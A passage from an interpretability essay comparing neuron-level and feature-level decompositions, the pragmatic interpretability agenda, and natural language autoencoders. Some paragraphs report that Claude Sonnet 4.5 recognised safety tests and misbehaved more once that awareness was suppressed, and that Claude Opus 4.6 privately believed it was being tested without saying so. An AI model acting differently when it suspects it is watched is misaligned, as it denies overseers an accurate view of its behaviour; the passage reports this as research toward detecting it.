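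Much of the new evidence comes from retraining the same image network, InceptionV1. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data, 99 to 100% were. Smaller versions represented broader concepts rather than packing unrelated ones together. For example, a smaller version had one neuron for all cars, where a larger version had several for different kinds.

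In a preliminary study of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of units have one main job and another 7% have two related jobs, counting a neuron's positive and negative activity as separate units. Many apparently unrelated jobs had a common history. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". testingthewaters (2026) notes in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that Goodfire found that removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations in a model raised its loss by only 2.9%.

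If Cammarata is right, researchers who find a conflict between neurons and learned features should usually start with the neurons. But Cammarata acknowledges that the percentages depend on what counts as one job and how much weak activity to include. A neuron with one clear job may also be only part of the unit that matters. The 28 neurons that Feucht and colleagues found in Llama 3.1 8B each follow a simple pattern, but the answer depends on the circles they form together. If neurons did have one clear job each, it would be easier to translate other explanations into neurons, but those explanations would still be needed.

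### Choosing a decomposition for its use

On the pragmatic view, researchers can make progress without settling whether a network has one correct decomposition. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explain why Google DeepMind's interpretability team stopped aiming for complete reverse-engineering. They regard it as "one bet among several" and want to judge it, like any other method, by whether it helps with specific tasks.

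Claude Sonnet 4.5 appeared to misbehave in 0% of Anthropic's existing safety tests, but it had become better at recognising when it was being tested. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a steering vector for this awareness, the rate of apparent misbehaviour rose to about 8%. The best vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and directions from sparse autoencoders did no better. The researchers did not need to know the model's correct decomposition to get this result.

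The DeepMind team spent much of 2024 improving how accurately sparse autoencoders rebuild activations, but in hindsight they learned more from trying the autoencoders on tasks. They had expected classifiers built from a few learned features to work better on unfamiliar data, and this expectation was mostly wrong. The features were more useful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for. A pragmatist with two conflicting explanations would therefore choose the one more useful for the purpose, and might use features to explore a model and a steering vector to change it.

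This approach works only if the task is a good test. Nanda and colleagues warn that a lie detector could do well on a benchmark by recognising explicit admissions, yet miss real deception. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that researchers should commit either to understanding the model or to improving a metric. But the two goals can overlap, because Nanda and colleagues also count predicting the results of interventions as a task. When two explanations predict different results, testing them this way is the same experiment that someone looking for the correct decomposition would run.

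Anthropic's interpretability team has moved in a similar direction. Its main goal used to be to understand models fully by decomposing them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact. Lindsey (2026) announced on December 3, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, that the team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so developers increasingly need to monitor what happens inside them. The team also continues basic research, including describing models at different levels of abstraction. This change in priorities doesn't settle whether a correct decomposition exists.

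Some newer tools do not divide activations into fixed units. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) trains one copy of a language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, these descriptions helped reveal cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. Training rewards accurate reconstruction but does not directly reward true descriptions, so the team checked its findings with other methods.

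A written description of an activation could conflict with a feature dictionary. For example, it might describe the model as suspecting a test when no feature for testing is active. Each tool's accuracy in earlier audits could guide which one to trust, but it wouldn't show which is right this time. To test the description, we could remove the suspicion from it, rebuild the activation from the edited text and put it back into the model, using a rebuild from the unedited description as a control. If the model then behaves as it does when it doesn't suspect a test, the dictionary has probably missed something that affects the model's behaviour.
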